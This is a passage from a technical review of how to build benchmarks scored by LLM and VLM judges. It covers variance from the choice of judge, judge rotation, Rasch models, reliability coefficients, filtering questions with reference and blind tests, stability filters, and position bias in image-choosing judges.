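The calculation treats each model separately. The model answers 80 questions once each, and one judge, picked at random from a panel of five text-only judges, scores all the answers. The model's average score would change with new questions, new answers and a new random judge. The choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in that average. The share is so large because averaging over 80 questions reduces the other sources of variation but not the effect of the judge's generosity or strictness. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge accounts for only 22% of the variance of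 a single score but 96% of the variance of the average.

For a ranking, the more relevant split is of the variance in average scores, which can be calculated from the paper's table of five models each scored by five judges. The model accounts for 43% of that variance, the judge for 35%, and the interaction between them (with a little noise) for 22%. Without the two weakest models, the model's share falls to under 1% and the judge's rises to 94%, which matches the paper's figure only by coincidence. The interaction then accounts for 6%, over six times the model's share. The benchmark easily separates strong models from weak ones, but the order of the top three depends on the judge.

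Part of the interaction comes from judges being harsher on some models than on others. GPT-5.2 scored Qwen's answers 1.04 points below the panel's average but its own answers only 0.05 below.

Zhu and colleagues propose shuffling the questions and rotating the judges. The first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and so on, until each judge has scored an equal share of every model's answers. Each judge's leniency or strictness towards a model then has equal weight in that model's average, so the judges' differences from the panel's average cancel out. This takes no more judge calls than using one judge throughout.

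The method was tested on samples drawn from the full data, with five judge calls per question. When a single judge scored everything, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of samples. This fell to 27% when all five judges scored one answer per question, and to 20% with rotation over five answers. With 50 calls per question, the top model differed from the panel's choice in 0.2% of samples with rotation, and still in about half with a single judge.

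The comparison uses the panel's own ranking as its reference, so it can't show whether the panel is right. Rotating judges doesn't remove errors that all five share. It also hides disagreement between judges, because only the average is reported. A builder would do better to run the full crossed design on a sample of items first, then rotate judges for the rest.

### The Coin Flip Judge's split into questions and noise

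Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two text-only OpenAI models score two answers to each of 29 questions, with 50 repeats. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and variation within questions accounted for the other 44.7%. Yagubyan interprets the differences between questions as real differences in quality and the variation within questions as the judges' random noise.

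This split has no term for the judge or the system, so it can't show the share of either. The part between questions includes differences in how hard the questions are, which cancel when every system answers the same ones. The 44.7% of the variance within questions probably includes more than noise, since separate estimates put noise at about 42% for one judge and 23% for the other. Differences between the two judges or between the two answers could account for the rest.

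Noise in single scores matters less for a benchmark average. Yagubyan estimates that repeated scores for the same question have a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. In an average over 100 questions, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Splitting the variance of raw scores has a weakness near the ends of the scale. A strict judge can take 20 points off a middling item but not off one that already scores close to zero, and the variance split counts this difference as interaction between judge and item. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Linacre developed in 1989, instead uses log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.

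Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to language models that rate text. In a benchmark's terms, the model for the chance of a rating of k instead of k − 1 is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = item quality − criterion difficulty − judge severity − threshold for k

Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to get high marks on, say, layout compared with clarity. The threshold is how much more it takes to move up to rating k. A program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, which puts items, criteria and judges on one scale. For yes-or-no verdicts, a judge one unit more severe would pass an item 27% of the time instead of 50%, or 87% instead of 95%. The model can handle incomplete data, as long as enough judges score the same items to link them all.

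*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists three strong assumptions of the basic model: all raters are equally consistent, all criteria separate good from bad equally well, and each rater is equally severe with everyone. A weak VLM judge can easily break the first and last. In the first made-up case, the gap between A and B is 0.74 on the log-odds scale with the strong judge and 0.33 with the weak one. No single severity value can reproduce this, because the weak judge narrows the gap as well as lowering both scores.

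Real judges also violate these assumptions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares text-only judges on student essays marked out of 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human marks and the harshest scored 189 below. The difference in severity also changed with essay quality. On another set of essays, judges' severity differed by 15–33% of the scale, while trained human raters differed by about 1%.

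Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments on ten criteria related to hate speech. They added a term to their statistical model for each pairing of a judge with a criterion. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant, so one severity value per judge wasn't enough. A benchmark builder could measure the judge-system interaction directly by adding a similar term for each pairing of a judge with a system.

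Passing the usual checks of fit doesn't rule out such patterns. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to 17 text-only judges' ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to eight people's ratings of the same summaries. Both models passed, but the ratings they predicted badly formed different patterns for people and judges. On factual consistency, the judges' ratings were hard to predict for 75% of the summaries and the people's ratings for 51%.

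### Reliability coefficients and the judge's ability

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that the reliability coefficient that usually comes with Rasch models and similar methods can depend almost entirely on the items. A builder may mistake it for a measure of the judge's quality.

In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten statements. Zhu had built the answers from known statements, so the correct verdicts were known too. A common coefficient called KR-20 is high when answers that satisfy one line of the checklist also tend to satisfy the others. With K lines and an average correlation r between them, it is roughly

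K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here r was 0.098, which gives a KR-20 of 0.52. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so rejecting the judge for low reliability would mean rejecting a perfect judge too. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

Zhu criticises Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, for this kind of reading. They gave each judge four versions of the same prompt, three of them with small changes such as typos or synonyms. They then fitted a model in which the chance of a rating of at least k is

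1 / (1 + exp(−a × (item quality − b_k)))

The value a measures how sharply a prompt version separates good items from bad, and b_k is the quality needed for rating k. The value of a can differ between versions, unlike in the basic Rasch model. Choi and colleagues write that low reliability suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", and they set the threshold at 0.7. But if the items are all about equally good, any judge will have low reliability.

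High reliability can also mislead, as Choi and colleagues' results for images show. Seven VLMs rated generated and edited images with reliability between 0.80 and 0.96, the highest of any task in the study. Yet every VLM was too sensitive to prompt wording by the study's own standard, and their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. Choi and colleagues conclude that the VLMs may be judging something other than what people mean by quality. Similarly, in Cong and colleagues' study, reliability was 0.95 for the judges and 0.86 for the people, but the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37.

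Zhu recommends also calculating the coefficient for the correct verdicts, where available, and reporting the judge's errors directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hit rate of 99.9% and a false-credit rate of 10.4%, so it credited missing content far too often. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the builder can see which lines to rewrite first.

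## Removing questions the judge cannot answer or can answer without looking

When a few questions cause many of a judge's errors, a benchmark builder can rewrite or drop them. Two tests find many such questions before the judge scores any system.

The *reference test* removes questions the judge gets wrong when shown an item that certainly contains the answer, such as the original photograph. This raises the hit rate, s, because a judge that can't find the answer in the original probably won't find it in a good copy either. The *blind test* removes questions the judge gets right without seeing the item. This lowers the false-credit rate, f, because the judge would probably give credit on those questions whatever the system had produced.

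The tests work best together. A question that the judge can answer from general knowledge always passes the reference test, so using that test alone can raise f as well as s.

Here is a made-up example with 100 four-option questions. The judge answers 60 of them correctly whenever the item contains the answer, and otherwise guesses. It answers another 16 correctly without looking at the item. It can't work out the other 24 from any item, so it always guesses on those. The table assumes that the blind test removes exactly the 16 questions the judge can answer without looking, and that the reference test runs only once, so 6 of the 24 pass it by luck.

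| Filter | Questions left | s | f | s − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Reference test only | 82 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Blind test only | 84 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Both tests | 66 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

If one system's items contain 20 percentage points more of the content than another's, the two systems' scores differ by 9 points on the full quiz and about 14 points on the filtered quiz, which keeps two-thirds of the questions.

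The builder removes every question the judge misses in the reference test, so the judge's accuracy on the reference items is then 100% by construction and can't serve as an estimate of s. To estimate s, the builder needs to ask the judge the remaining questions again.

### Setting up the tests

1. Use the model that will score the systems, with the same instructions, image resolution and number of video frames. A stronger model would let through questions that the actual judge can't answer. Stronger models and people are more useful for a separate job, which is checking that the questions and expected answers are right.

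2. Pick reference items that are no harder to read than the items the systems produce. A whole paper is a poor reference for a one-page poster. In Pang and colleagues' poster quiz, the open models answered only about half of the questions correctly with the full paper, so a reference test based on it could remove many questions just because papers are long.

3. In the reference test, shuffle the options and drop any question the judge misses. Allow "can't tell" if the benchmark will allow it, and count it as a miss. A lucky guess can pass, so it helps to repeat the test.

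4. In the blind test, shuffle the options, ask each question several times and don't allow "can't tell". A cautious judge may otherwise decline to answer a question it would get right, then answer it from general knowledge once it has an item to look at.

5. Set the blind test's threshold above chance for the number of options. In ten attempts at a four-option question, random guessing gives 2.5 correct answers on average. Dropping every question with four or more correct answers would also remove 22% of the questions on which the judge is purely guessing. Setting the limit at six or more reduces this loss to 2%, but lets through more questions that the judge half knows.

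6. Keep the removed questions, with their type and the test they failed. People should look at a sample, because the fault may lie in the question, and the next judge will need a new filter.

### A reference test on generated video

In *Beyond Prompt Imitation*, Ding, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a small video generator could reproduce a target clip as they gave it more information about the clip, from a one-sentence caption up to the first frame and a video showing how far away everything was. The 954 target clips came from commercial AI video generators such as Sora, Veo 3 and Kling.

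One of their measures was a checklist. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote questions from 12 frames of each target, some about true statements and some about plausible false ones. The judge, InternVL3.5-8B, then answered them for the generator's attempt. The score is the average of the share of true statements the judge confirms and the share of false ones it rejects.

Ding and colleagues first had the judge answer the questions about the targets. It confirmed 92.5% of the true statements and rejected 92.4% of the false ones. The table gives its errors for the main types of question. The last column gives the share of questions that the filter removes, calculated from the other columns and the number of questions of each type.

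| Question type | Questions | True statements missed | False statements accepted | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1,714 | 1.9% | 3.6% | 3% |
| Style | 1,350 | 2.3% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Subject | 2,243 | 2.2% | 8.6% | 4% |
| Count | 1,154 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 9% |
| Action | 2,517 | 9.7% | 10.6% | 10% |
| Camera | 1,935 | 19.8% | 2.9% | 11% |
| Order of events | 478 | 27.0% | 12.8% | 23% |

Ding and colleagues conclude from the matching overall rates that the checklist has no bias towards yes, but the rates for individual question types are less balanced. The judge leans towards no on camera questions, probably because a slow zoom is hard to see in a few sampled frames. It leans towards yes on counting questions and accepts numbers that are off by one. A generator that is good at camera movement would therefore lose more from this judge's errors than one that is good at scenery.

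The filter drops every question the judge answered wrongly about the target. Suppose a target contains a slow zoom that the judge doesn't notice. If the generator reproduces the zoom, the judge will probably miss it again, and without the filter the generator would lose a point for something it did correctly. The filter doesn't catch errors that the judge makes only on the generator's clips, which may be blurrier or stranger than the targets.

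After filtering, 951 of the 954 clips were still usable, though a clip needed only two true statements and one false one to qualify.

Some of the surviving questions may also have passed by luck. If every miss on a true statement was a random guess, about as many guesses would have been right. For statements about the order of events, 27 of every 73 surviving questions, more than a third, would then have passed by luck. Some misses must have other causes, so the real share is probably lower.

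Another weakness is that an accurate judge would give a blank clip about half marks, because it would correctly reject all the false statements. The reference test can't fix this, because the judge also answers those questions correctly on the target.

The filtered checklist predicted human preferences poorly. Ten people compared pairs of the generator's clips with the target, and a majority preferred one clip in 122 of the pairs. The checklist gave both clips the same score in 49 of these. In the other 73, it agreed with the majority 57.5% of the time, with an interval of 47% to 68%, so it may have done no better than chance. One probable reason is that the questions were too easy to satisfy. On the 148 targets taken from users' videos, the generator satisfied 88% of the filtered checklist when given only a detailed caption. The same model wrote the questions and the captions, so the two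 probably covered much of the same content.

### Blind tests with one model and with 27

In Yang and colleagues' caption benchmark, the judge reads a caption and never sees the image, so a blind test has to withhold both. They ran the blind test with Qwen2.5 72B, which later serves as the judge. They told it that it couldn't see the image and had to answer with a single letter. It answered each question ten times with the options in random order, and they discarded the question if the model's accuracy was at least slightly above chance for that number of options.

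Shuffling the options matters because models can favour a position in the list. If the order never changed, a model that always picks the second option would get some questions right ten times out of ten without knowing anything about them. With shuffled options, it is right only about a quarter of the time. A model that always picks "white" for the colour of a toilet gets the same result in any order, and the test correctly counts this as prior knowledge.

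In a separate test, Yang and colleagues gave candidate judges no caption but let them choose "Cannot answer from the caption". Qwen2.5 72B chose this option for up to 92.61% of questions. This test is closer to the benchmark's conditions, and the result suggests that the judge rarely guesses when a caption is useless. The forced-choice test is still needed to find questions the judge could answer from general knowledge if a vague caption led it to try.

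Two VLMs that were shown the images, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also checked the benchmark's questions. Each could pick an answer or flag the question as ambiguous, impossible to answer from the image or unsuitable for testing captions. Questions for which both picked the expected answer went straight into the benchmark, and people corrected or discarded the rest. Yang and colleagues estimate that this saved more than 90% of the reviewing work.

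They checked 50 questions from each of four subject areas before and after this stage. The share of sound questions rose from 86% to 97% for everyday photographs, from 88% to 99% for documents, from 88% to 100% for shopping pages and from 86% to 95% for scenes for robots. (Marking 50 questions once each can give only even percentages, so the odd ones must come from some kind of averaging.) These gains come from the VLM and human check, so they don't measure how well the blind test worked.

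This check resembles a reference test, with two differences. Models other than the judge ran it, so it mainly removed bad questions rather than questions that are hard for Qwen2.5 72B. Failed questions also went to a person instead of being dropped, so hard but sound questions could be kept.

Most questions entered the benchmark because GPT-5 and Gemini had already answered them correctly, so GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% when it answered from the images is partly a result of this selection.

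Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, ran a much stricter blind test for DatBench, a collection of 33 cleaned-up datasets. DatBench measures VLMs, so it tests potential judges rather than items, but the filter works the same way. They gave 27 small VLMs the questions without the images and discarded any open-ended question that even one model answered correctly.

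They had to set higher thresholds for multiple-choice questions. If 27 models guess at random on a four-option question, at least one will be right 99.96% of the time, so the strict rule would remove almost every such question.

The blind test removed 72.07% of the questions in DatBench's "General" category. The great majority of questions in that category come from VQA-v2, an older dataset, so this figure shouldn't be taken as typical of new benchmarks. Some removed questions have standard answers, such as how many stages a mosquito goes through as it develops. Others need only arithmetic, such as how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30.

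How much the image matters depends on the subject. Without images, the models' accuracy fell by 60.2 percentage points on counting but only 13.0 on mathematics. If a benchmark's builder reports only the total share of questions removed, readers can't tell which parts of the benchmark shrank.

### Letting the judge say that it can't tell

Another way to lower f is to give the judge an alternative to guessing. Pang and colleagues' poster quiz and the similar one in Vinaykumar and colleagues' *Any2Poster* let a reader answer that the information isn't available. This keeps every question, but it works only if the judge uses the option when it should.

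*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much judges differ in this by having three judges read the same captions from three VLMs. The benchmark has 25,650 questions on 346 images, which a text-only judge answers from captions. Besides four possible answers, the judge can choose "Not mentioned / Cannot be determined", which scores zero.

| Captions by | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
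|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 68.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.5% | 63.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.1% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The ranking is the same in each column, but the scores differ by up to 36 points. Huang and colleagues think this is mainly because some judges decline to answer more readily than others. A rough calculation supports this explanation for the two higher-scoring judges. Qwen3-32B declined 26.3% of the questions about Gemini's captions. Guessing at random on those would have added 6.6 points and raised its score to 75.3%, close to Llama's 78.2%. The remaining 3 points could come from better-than-random guesses or from Llama finding answers that Qwen3-32B missed.

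A higher score here therefore doesn't mean a better judge. If Llama does guess more, telling it to decline when unsure hasn't lowered its f much, so the builder should measure f for the judge in use instead of relying on the instruction.

Huang and colleagues also report "effective accuracy", the share of correct answers among the questions the judge answered. Overall accuracy is effective accuracy times the share of questions answered. Separating these two shares distinguishes captions that leave things out from captions that lead to wrong answers, though the judge's own mistakes affect both.

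Effective accuracy is a bad basis for a ranking, however. Among 13 captioning models it ranged only from 92.7% to 94.5%, and GPT-4o had the highest value even though the judge answered just 36.4% of the questions from its captions. Because declined questions are left out, each system is scored on a different set, and a system that mentions only the obvious gets easier questions than one that tries to describe everything. The reference and blind tests avoid this problem because they leave the same set of questions for all systems.

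### Filtering narrows what the benchmark measures

A reference test keeps the questions this judge finds easy. In Ding and colleagues' checklist, camera movement and the order of events made up 18% of the true statements but about half of those the filter removed. The overall mix didn't change much, since statements about order fell only from 4.8% to 3.8% of the total. But the remaining statements of each type are probably the simplest, such as those about a fast zoom or two events that look very different. A generator that often gets the order of events wrong may lose few points on such a test.

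Filtering would also remove questions about small print from a poster quiz if the judge reads small print badly. The filtered quiz would be fairer to a system that prints details in small type, because the judge's misreadings would no longer lower its score. But the system would also get no credit for including those details, so the quiz could no longer distinguish it from a system that left them out.

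A question that every model misses may also be faulty, and finding out requires looking at it. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine the questions that all 27 models got wrong, along with the images and expected answers. It found fault with 2,198 of 2,560 questions about driving scenes, often because the expected answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. In ChartQAPro, a set of difficult chart questions, it found fault with only 335 of 693, and the rest were sound questions that were too hard for the models. Joshi and colleagues reserved up to 20% of the short version of DatBench for these hard but sound questions so that stronger models would have room to improve on earlier scores. The builder of an item benchmark could keep such questions in a separate list and have people or a stronger judge answer them.

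The blind test also narrows the benchmark towards unusual content. "What colour is the toilet?" fails the test if the toilet is white and may pass if it is green. This suits a benchmark of VLMs, because a correct "white" doesn't prove that the model looked. For a benchmark of generated images, typical cases matter too. A judge can say without looking that a hand has five fingers, so a strict blind test would remove a question about the number of fingers, even though image generators have often drawn hands with six.

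A question about typical content is worth keeping if the judge reports what is in the picture even when that content is wrong. The blind test can't establish this because the judge gets no picture. Before dropping such questions, the builder can try them on a few items with the wrong content and keep the questions on which the judge notices the error.

A filter also makes the benchmark specific to the judge used for filtering. A new judge may read small print easily but miscount, so the old filter would remove questions the new judge can answer and keep some it can't. Running the filter again for each judge solves this, but the judges then answer different questions and their scores aren't comparable. To compare judges, the builder needs to use either the full set of questions or only those that pass the filter with both judges.

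A benchmark should report scores before and after filtering, separately for each type of question, and state how many questions each test removed. If all systems gain about the same amount from the reference test, it has probably removed errors that affected them equally. If the ranking changes, the breakdown by type shows which types to examine. In Joshi and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original general questions (78.9% to 70.3%) but lower after cleaning (59.8% to 62.1%). The cleaning included the blind test, changes to the multiple-choice format and the removal of faulty questions, so the final scores alone don't show which step reversed the order.

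### When the original shouldn't set the limit

A reference test assumes that if the judge can't answer a question from the original, it can't answer it from any system's version either, but a result from VCode, a benchmark of images redrawn as code, gives reason to doubt this. On VCode's questions about depth and distance, the judge did slightly better with GPT-5's drawings than with the originals. The difference may be chance, but a drawing made of a few flat shapes could well make it easier to see which object is in front.

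If a drawing can make a question easier, the reference test removes the questions on which it could have improved the model's answer. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of images with their code, for example, the model scored 5 percentage points lower from the code, losing 30 correct answers and gaining 20. A reference test would keep only the 148 questions, out of 200, that the model had answered correctly from the original images. On those, the originals would score 100% by construction and the code would score 118 out of 148, or 80%. The gap would grow from 5 points to 20 because the test removes the 20 gains but keeps all 30 losses.

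Some of those gains and losses are probably due to chance. A second run on the originals would show what share of the 148 correct answers the model repeats, and that share is a fairer standard for the code than 100%.

Whether the test is unfair depends on the benchmark's purpose. If a system only has to preserve what was in the original, it should not get extra credit for making a question easier, and the test is reasonable as long as it affects all systems' scores about equally. The test is unfair when making things clearer is part of the task, as with posters, diagrams and captions. It also distorts the ranking when one system simplifies and another copies every detail, because it removes more of the questions on which the simplifying system could have gained credit.

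One solution is to ask the judge the question again with an easier reference, such as an enlarged crop of the relevant area of a photograph or the paragraph of a paper that contains the answer. If the judge still fails, the problem is more likely to be the question or the judge's reasoning, which a better poster or drawing couldn't fix. If it succeeds, the question should stay in, since a system that presents the same content clearly could get the judge to answer it.

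## Keeping questions and judges whose verdicts are stable

The reference and blind tests select questions by whether the judge gets them right. Builders also select for *stability*, which is how often the judge repeats its verdict when it is run again or when the wording or order of options changes. Measuring stability doesn't require an answer key, so builders can also do it for ratings and side-by-side choices. They can use stability to select questions, individual verdicts or judges.

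| Selecting | Procedure | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Before scoring, ask the judge each question several times about a few trial items, shuffling the options and rewording the instructions | Drop the question if the verdict on any trial item changes |
| Verdicts | During scoring, ask for each verdict several times with a different order or wording | Keep the verdict only if all attempts agree, or use the majority verdict |
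| Judges | Run each candidate judge several times on the same sample of questions and items | Among judges that are accurate enough, choose the one whose verdicts change least |

Dropping a question removes it for every system, so the scores stay comparable. Dropping individual verdicts is riskier because it leaves each system with a different set of questions, which is also the problem with effective accuracy. Taking the majority verdict avoids this problem.

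Repeating an identical request detects only randomness. This randomness persists even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove it. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 43 video clips five times with the same request. Its accuracy averaged 73%, and its best and worst runs differed by 7 percentage points, or three clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its label across runs for between 16% and 37% of the clips, depending on the set-up. VLMs can be much steadier on other tasks. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), Claude compared pairs of images three times each, and its choice changed for only 1–2% of pairs.

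Reordering the options shows whether a judge favors a position in the list, and rewording shows whether its verdict depends on a particular phrase. A judge that always gives the same verdict on an identical prompt can still fail either check.

### Why repetition helps and when it doesn't

In this example, with made-up numbers, a judge takes a reference test of 100 four-option questions. It can read the content needed for 60 of them and gets 95% of those right. It guesses on the other 40 and gets 25% right.

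If the builder keeps every question the judge gets right once, 57 readable questions and 10 lucky guesses remain, so 15% of the 67 questions are lucky guesses. If the judge has to be right in three independent runs, a readable question is kept with probability 0.95³ = 0.857 and a guess with probability 0.25³ = 0.016. About 52 questions remain, and 1% of them are lucky guesses.

The stricter rule also loses about six readable questions that a single run would have kept. Requiring four right answers out of five works better because one wrong answer no longer removes a question. This rule keeps about 59 questions, again with 1% lucky guesses.

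These calculations assume that the judge makes a new guess on each run. Suppose instead that it always picks the most plausible-sounding option on the 40 questions it can't read, and gets 10 of them right. Repeating the run then removes none of those 10. The three-run rule keeps 51 readable questions and 10 lucky ones, so 16% are lucky, slightly more than after a single run.

The result is worse without an answer key. If the builder keeps every question that gets the same answer three times, all 40 unreadable questions pass, and about a third of the questions kept get the same wrong answer every time. Shuffling the options doesn't help, because the judge follows the option's content, not its position.

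*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such a mistake a *self-consistent error* and defines it strictly. The model's default answer must be wrong, and 15 random samples must all mean the same as that answer. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how common stable errors are in text-only finance questions. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question and three altered versions of it, with changes such as reordered options, rewording or translation.

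The models were answering exam questions, as a judge does in a quiz, and were wrong in 8.7% of cases. Keeping only highly consistent answers retained 90% of cases and lowered the error rate to 5.8%. But 60% of the wrong answers passed this filter, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Both models were consistently wrong in 159 cases, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring the two models to agree would therefore have left many of the errors in place.

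Stable errors may be more common in models that reason before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared language models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. If a builder turns on a judge's reasoning, agreement between runs may therefore be weaker evidence that the verdict is correct.

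### Filtering criteria in two text-only benchmarks

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used stability as one of several filters. The benchmark ranks 16 language models by their replies in 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 pass-or-fail criteria, about 13 per conversation, and three text-only judges from different model families applied them.

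Five filters then removed 4,512 criteria, or 34.9%. Two filters dropped criteria that every model passed or every model failed. Another dropped criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. The stability filter had GPT-4.1 judge one model's replies three times at temperature zero and dropped any criterion whose verdict changed. The last filter dropped questions that had no criteria left.

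The stability filter used a single judge and replies from a single model, Qwen3-30B. A criterion may have stable verdicts in that test because Qwen3-30B's reply clearly passes or fails it, but its verdicts may still vary when another model's reply is borderline.

Before filtering, any two judges gave at least 14 of the 16 models the same rank. After filtering, all three judges ranked the models identically, and the average gap between neighbouring models rose from 2.22 points to 3.26. But the share of verdicts on which the three judges were unanimous fell from 87.6% to 83.8%, so they must have been unanimous on about 95% of the verdicts that the filters removed. The filters mostly removed easy criteria rather than disputed ones, so these results don't show that removing unstable criteria made the judges agree.

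That also explains the wider gaps. If all 16 models had received the same verdict on every removed criterion, the gaps would have grown by 54% because fewer criteria remained. They actually grew by 47%. Most of the agreement between judges came from an earlier step, in which Malaquias Junior and colleagues replaced a single 1–10 rating with pass-or-fail criteria. This raised the number of shared ranks from 7 to 14.

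Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) filtered much more heavily in *FinResearchBench II*. They collected reports from 10 AI research products on 104 financial questions, and language models wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria from those reports. Three text-only judges applied each criterion to all 10 reports on its question. The first filter, for "consistency", kept a criterion only if the three judges agreed on every report, so it measured agreement between judges rather than between repeated runs. The second filter kept criteria that at least one report passed and at least one failed.

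| Criteria kept | Total | Average per question | Gap between best and worst product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14,450 | 139 | – |
| After the consistency filter | 3,687 | 35 | 25.6 points |
| After both filters | 2,600 | 25 | 36.4 points |

The consistency filter probably also removed many sound criteria. In a separate check with three repeated runs, 9% of verdicts changed at least once, so about 3% of single verdicts differed from the judge's usual one. Each criterion needs 30 verdicts, three for each of 10 reports. If the deviations were spread evenly, chance alone would break the agreement on about 60% of criteria, even if the judges' usual verdicts matched. The real figure should be lower, because borderline criteria probably account for most of the changes.

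The filter may also change what the benchmark measures. Verdicts on insight changed in 10.0% of cases, compared with 6.9% for verdicts on following instructions, so the filter tends to favour simple checks over harder questions about quality.

Luan and colleagues had independent evidence that the surviving verdicts were sound. Three financial analysts applied some of the same criteria, and in the 2,867 cases where the analysts agreed among themselves and the judges did too, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. This figure excludes cases where the analysts disagreed with one another, but it is better evidence than agreement between judges alone.

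### Choosing questions because they separate the systems

The second filter in *FinResearchBench II* left the ranking unchanged and widened the spread of scores, which Luan and colleagues describe as a gain in the benchmark's power to tell products apart. Both results follow from arithmetic, because the filter removed 1,087 criteria on which all ten products had received the same verdict. Removing them takes the same number of passes from every product, so the order can't change, and dividing by 2,600 instead of 3,687 multiplies every gap between scores by 1.42.

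Kimi, the best product, passes 945 more criteria than Perplexity, the worst, both before and after the filter. The filter widens the gap between them from 25.6 to 36.4 points but adds no evidence that Kimi is better. The gap would have widened by the same factor if the judges had simply been rewarding longer reports.

Dropping such criteria doesn't harm the ranking of those ten products, but it can hurt when you add a new product, because that product loses no points for failing something all ten got right.

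*Prosa* excludes criteria that the best models fail and the worst passes. This rule is more clearly circular, because it uses the ranking to choose the evidence for the ranking. If the two leading programs in a poster benchmark used tiny type, both would fail a question about legible type, and the weakest program might pass it. The filter would then remove the question as faulty, along with its evidence of a real weakness in the leaders. If the leaders were ahead only because the judge favoured their style, the filter would also tend to protect that advantage.

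Luan and colleagues tested whether their second filter depended on the particular products. For each of the 120 ways to choose seven of the ten products, they selected criteria using those seven and then ranked all ten. The rank correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.978 and never fell below 0.891. This suggests that the ranking depends little on which products are used to select the criteria, though the criteria had come from all ten products' reports, so the three left-out products still had some influence. The test also can't detect a preference that all three judges share.

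A builder can avoid most of the circularity by using systems outside the ranking to select questions, then finalizing the question list before scoring the ranked systems.

### Keeping choices that survive reordering

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) studied the selection of individual verdicts with VLM judges. Its 300 prompts come from CulturalFrames, a public dataset of generated images showing everyday life in ten countries, such as a family lunch in Chile. Each prompt has three or four images from different generators. People had rated how well each image matched its prompt, and each image's score is the average of their ratings, from 0 to 1.

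The main judge was Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It saw each prompt with all its images and picked one, without seeing the human ratings. It did this three times, with the images rotated so that a different one came first each time. Seo measured the gain over random choice, which is the human score of the chosen image minus the average score of all the images for that prompt. Always picking the best image would gain 0.199, but the judge gained only 0.039 with the images in their original order.

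The judge favored whichever image came first, picking it in 49% of calls when chance would give 28%. Its choice changed with the order on 60% of prompts. On the Chilean lunch prompt it picked the first image every time, so the human score of the image it chose was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83, depending only on the order.

This preference would badly distort a ranking of image generators. In the original order, which usually put the same generator first, the judge picked images by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on 41.3% of prompts and images by GPT-Image on 41.0%, so the two looked equally good. Over all three orders, their shares were 17.6% and 57.9%. The second result fits much better with the human ratings, which averaged 0.66 and 0.85.

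Seo then kept a choice only if the judge picked the same image in all three orders. The table compares the 4B judge's results with those of Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model from the same family.

| | 4B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the first image (chance: 27.8%) | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| Prompts that passed the filter | 40.3% | 57.0% |
| Gain over random, all prompts | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Gain on prompts that passed | 0.141 | 0.118 |
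| Gain on prompts that failed | −0.030 | 0.068 |

For the 4B judge, the filter separated good choices from bad ones. It works because a judge that only follows position picks a different image in each rotation, so it never passes. Seo argues that the prompts that passed weren't easier, since their best and worst images differed more in human score (by 0.45 on average, against 0.40 for the rest), so a wrong choice could lose more. This argument isn't decisive, because images that differ more are also easier to tell apart. But the gap between 0.45 and 0.40 is too small to explain such a large change in the gain.

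The 8B judge had almost no preference for the first image, so the filter had little of that bias to remove. Its choice still changed with the order of the images on 43% of prompts, but on those prompts it did clearly better than random. It may have been switching between two good images, though Seo didn't test this. Seo concludes that for this judge the filter "mostly discards good decisions". This rests on an average, so some of the discarded choices were surely bad. The choices that passed were also somewhat better than the discarded ones.

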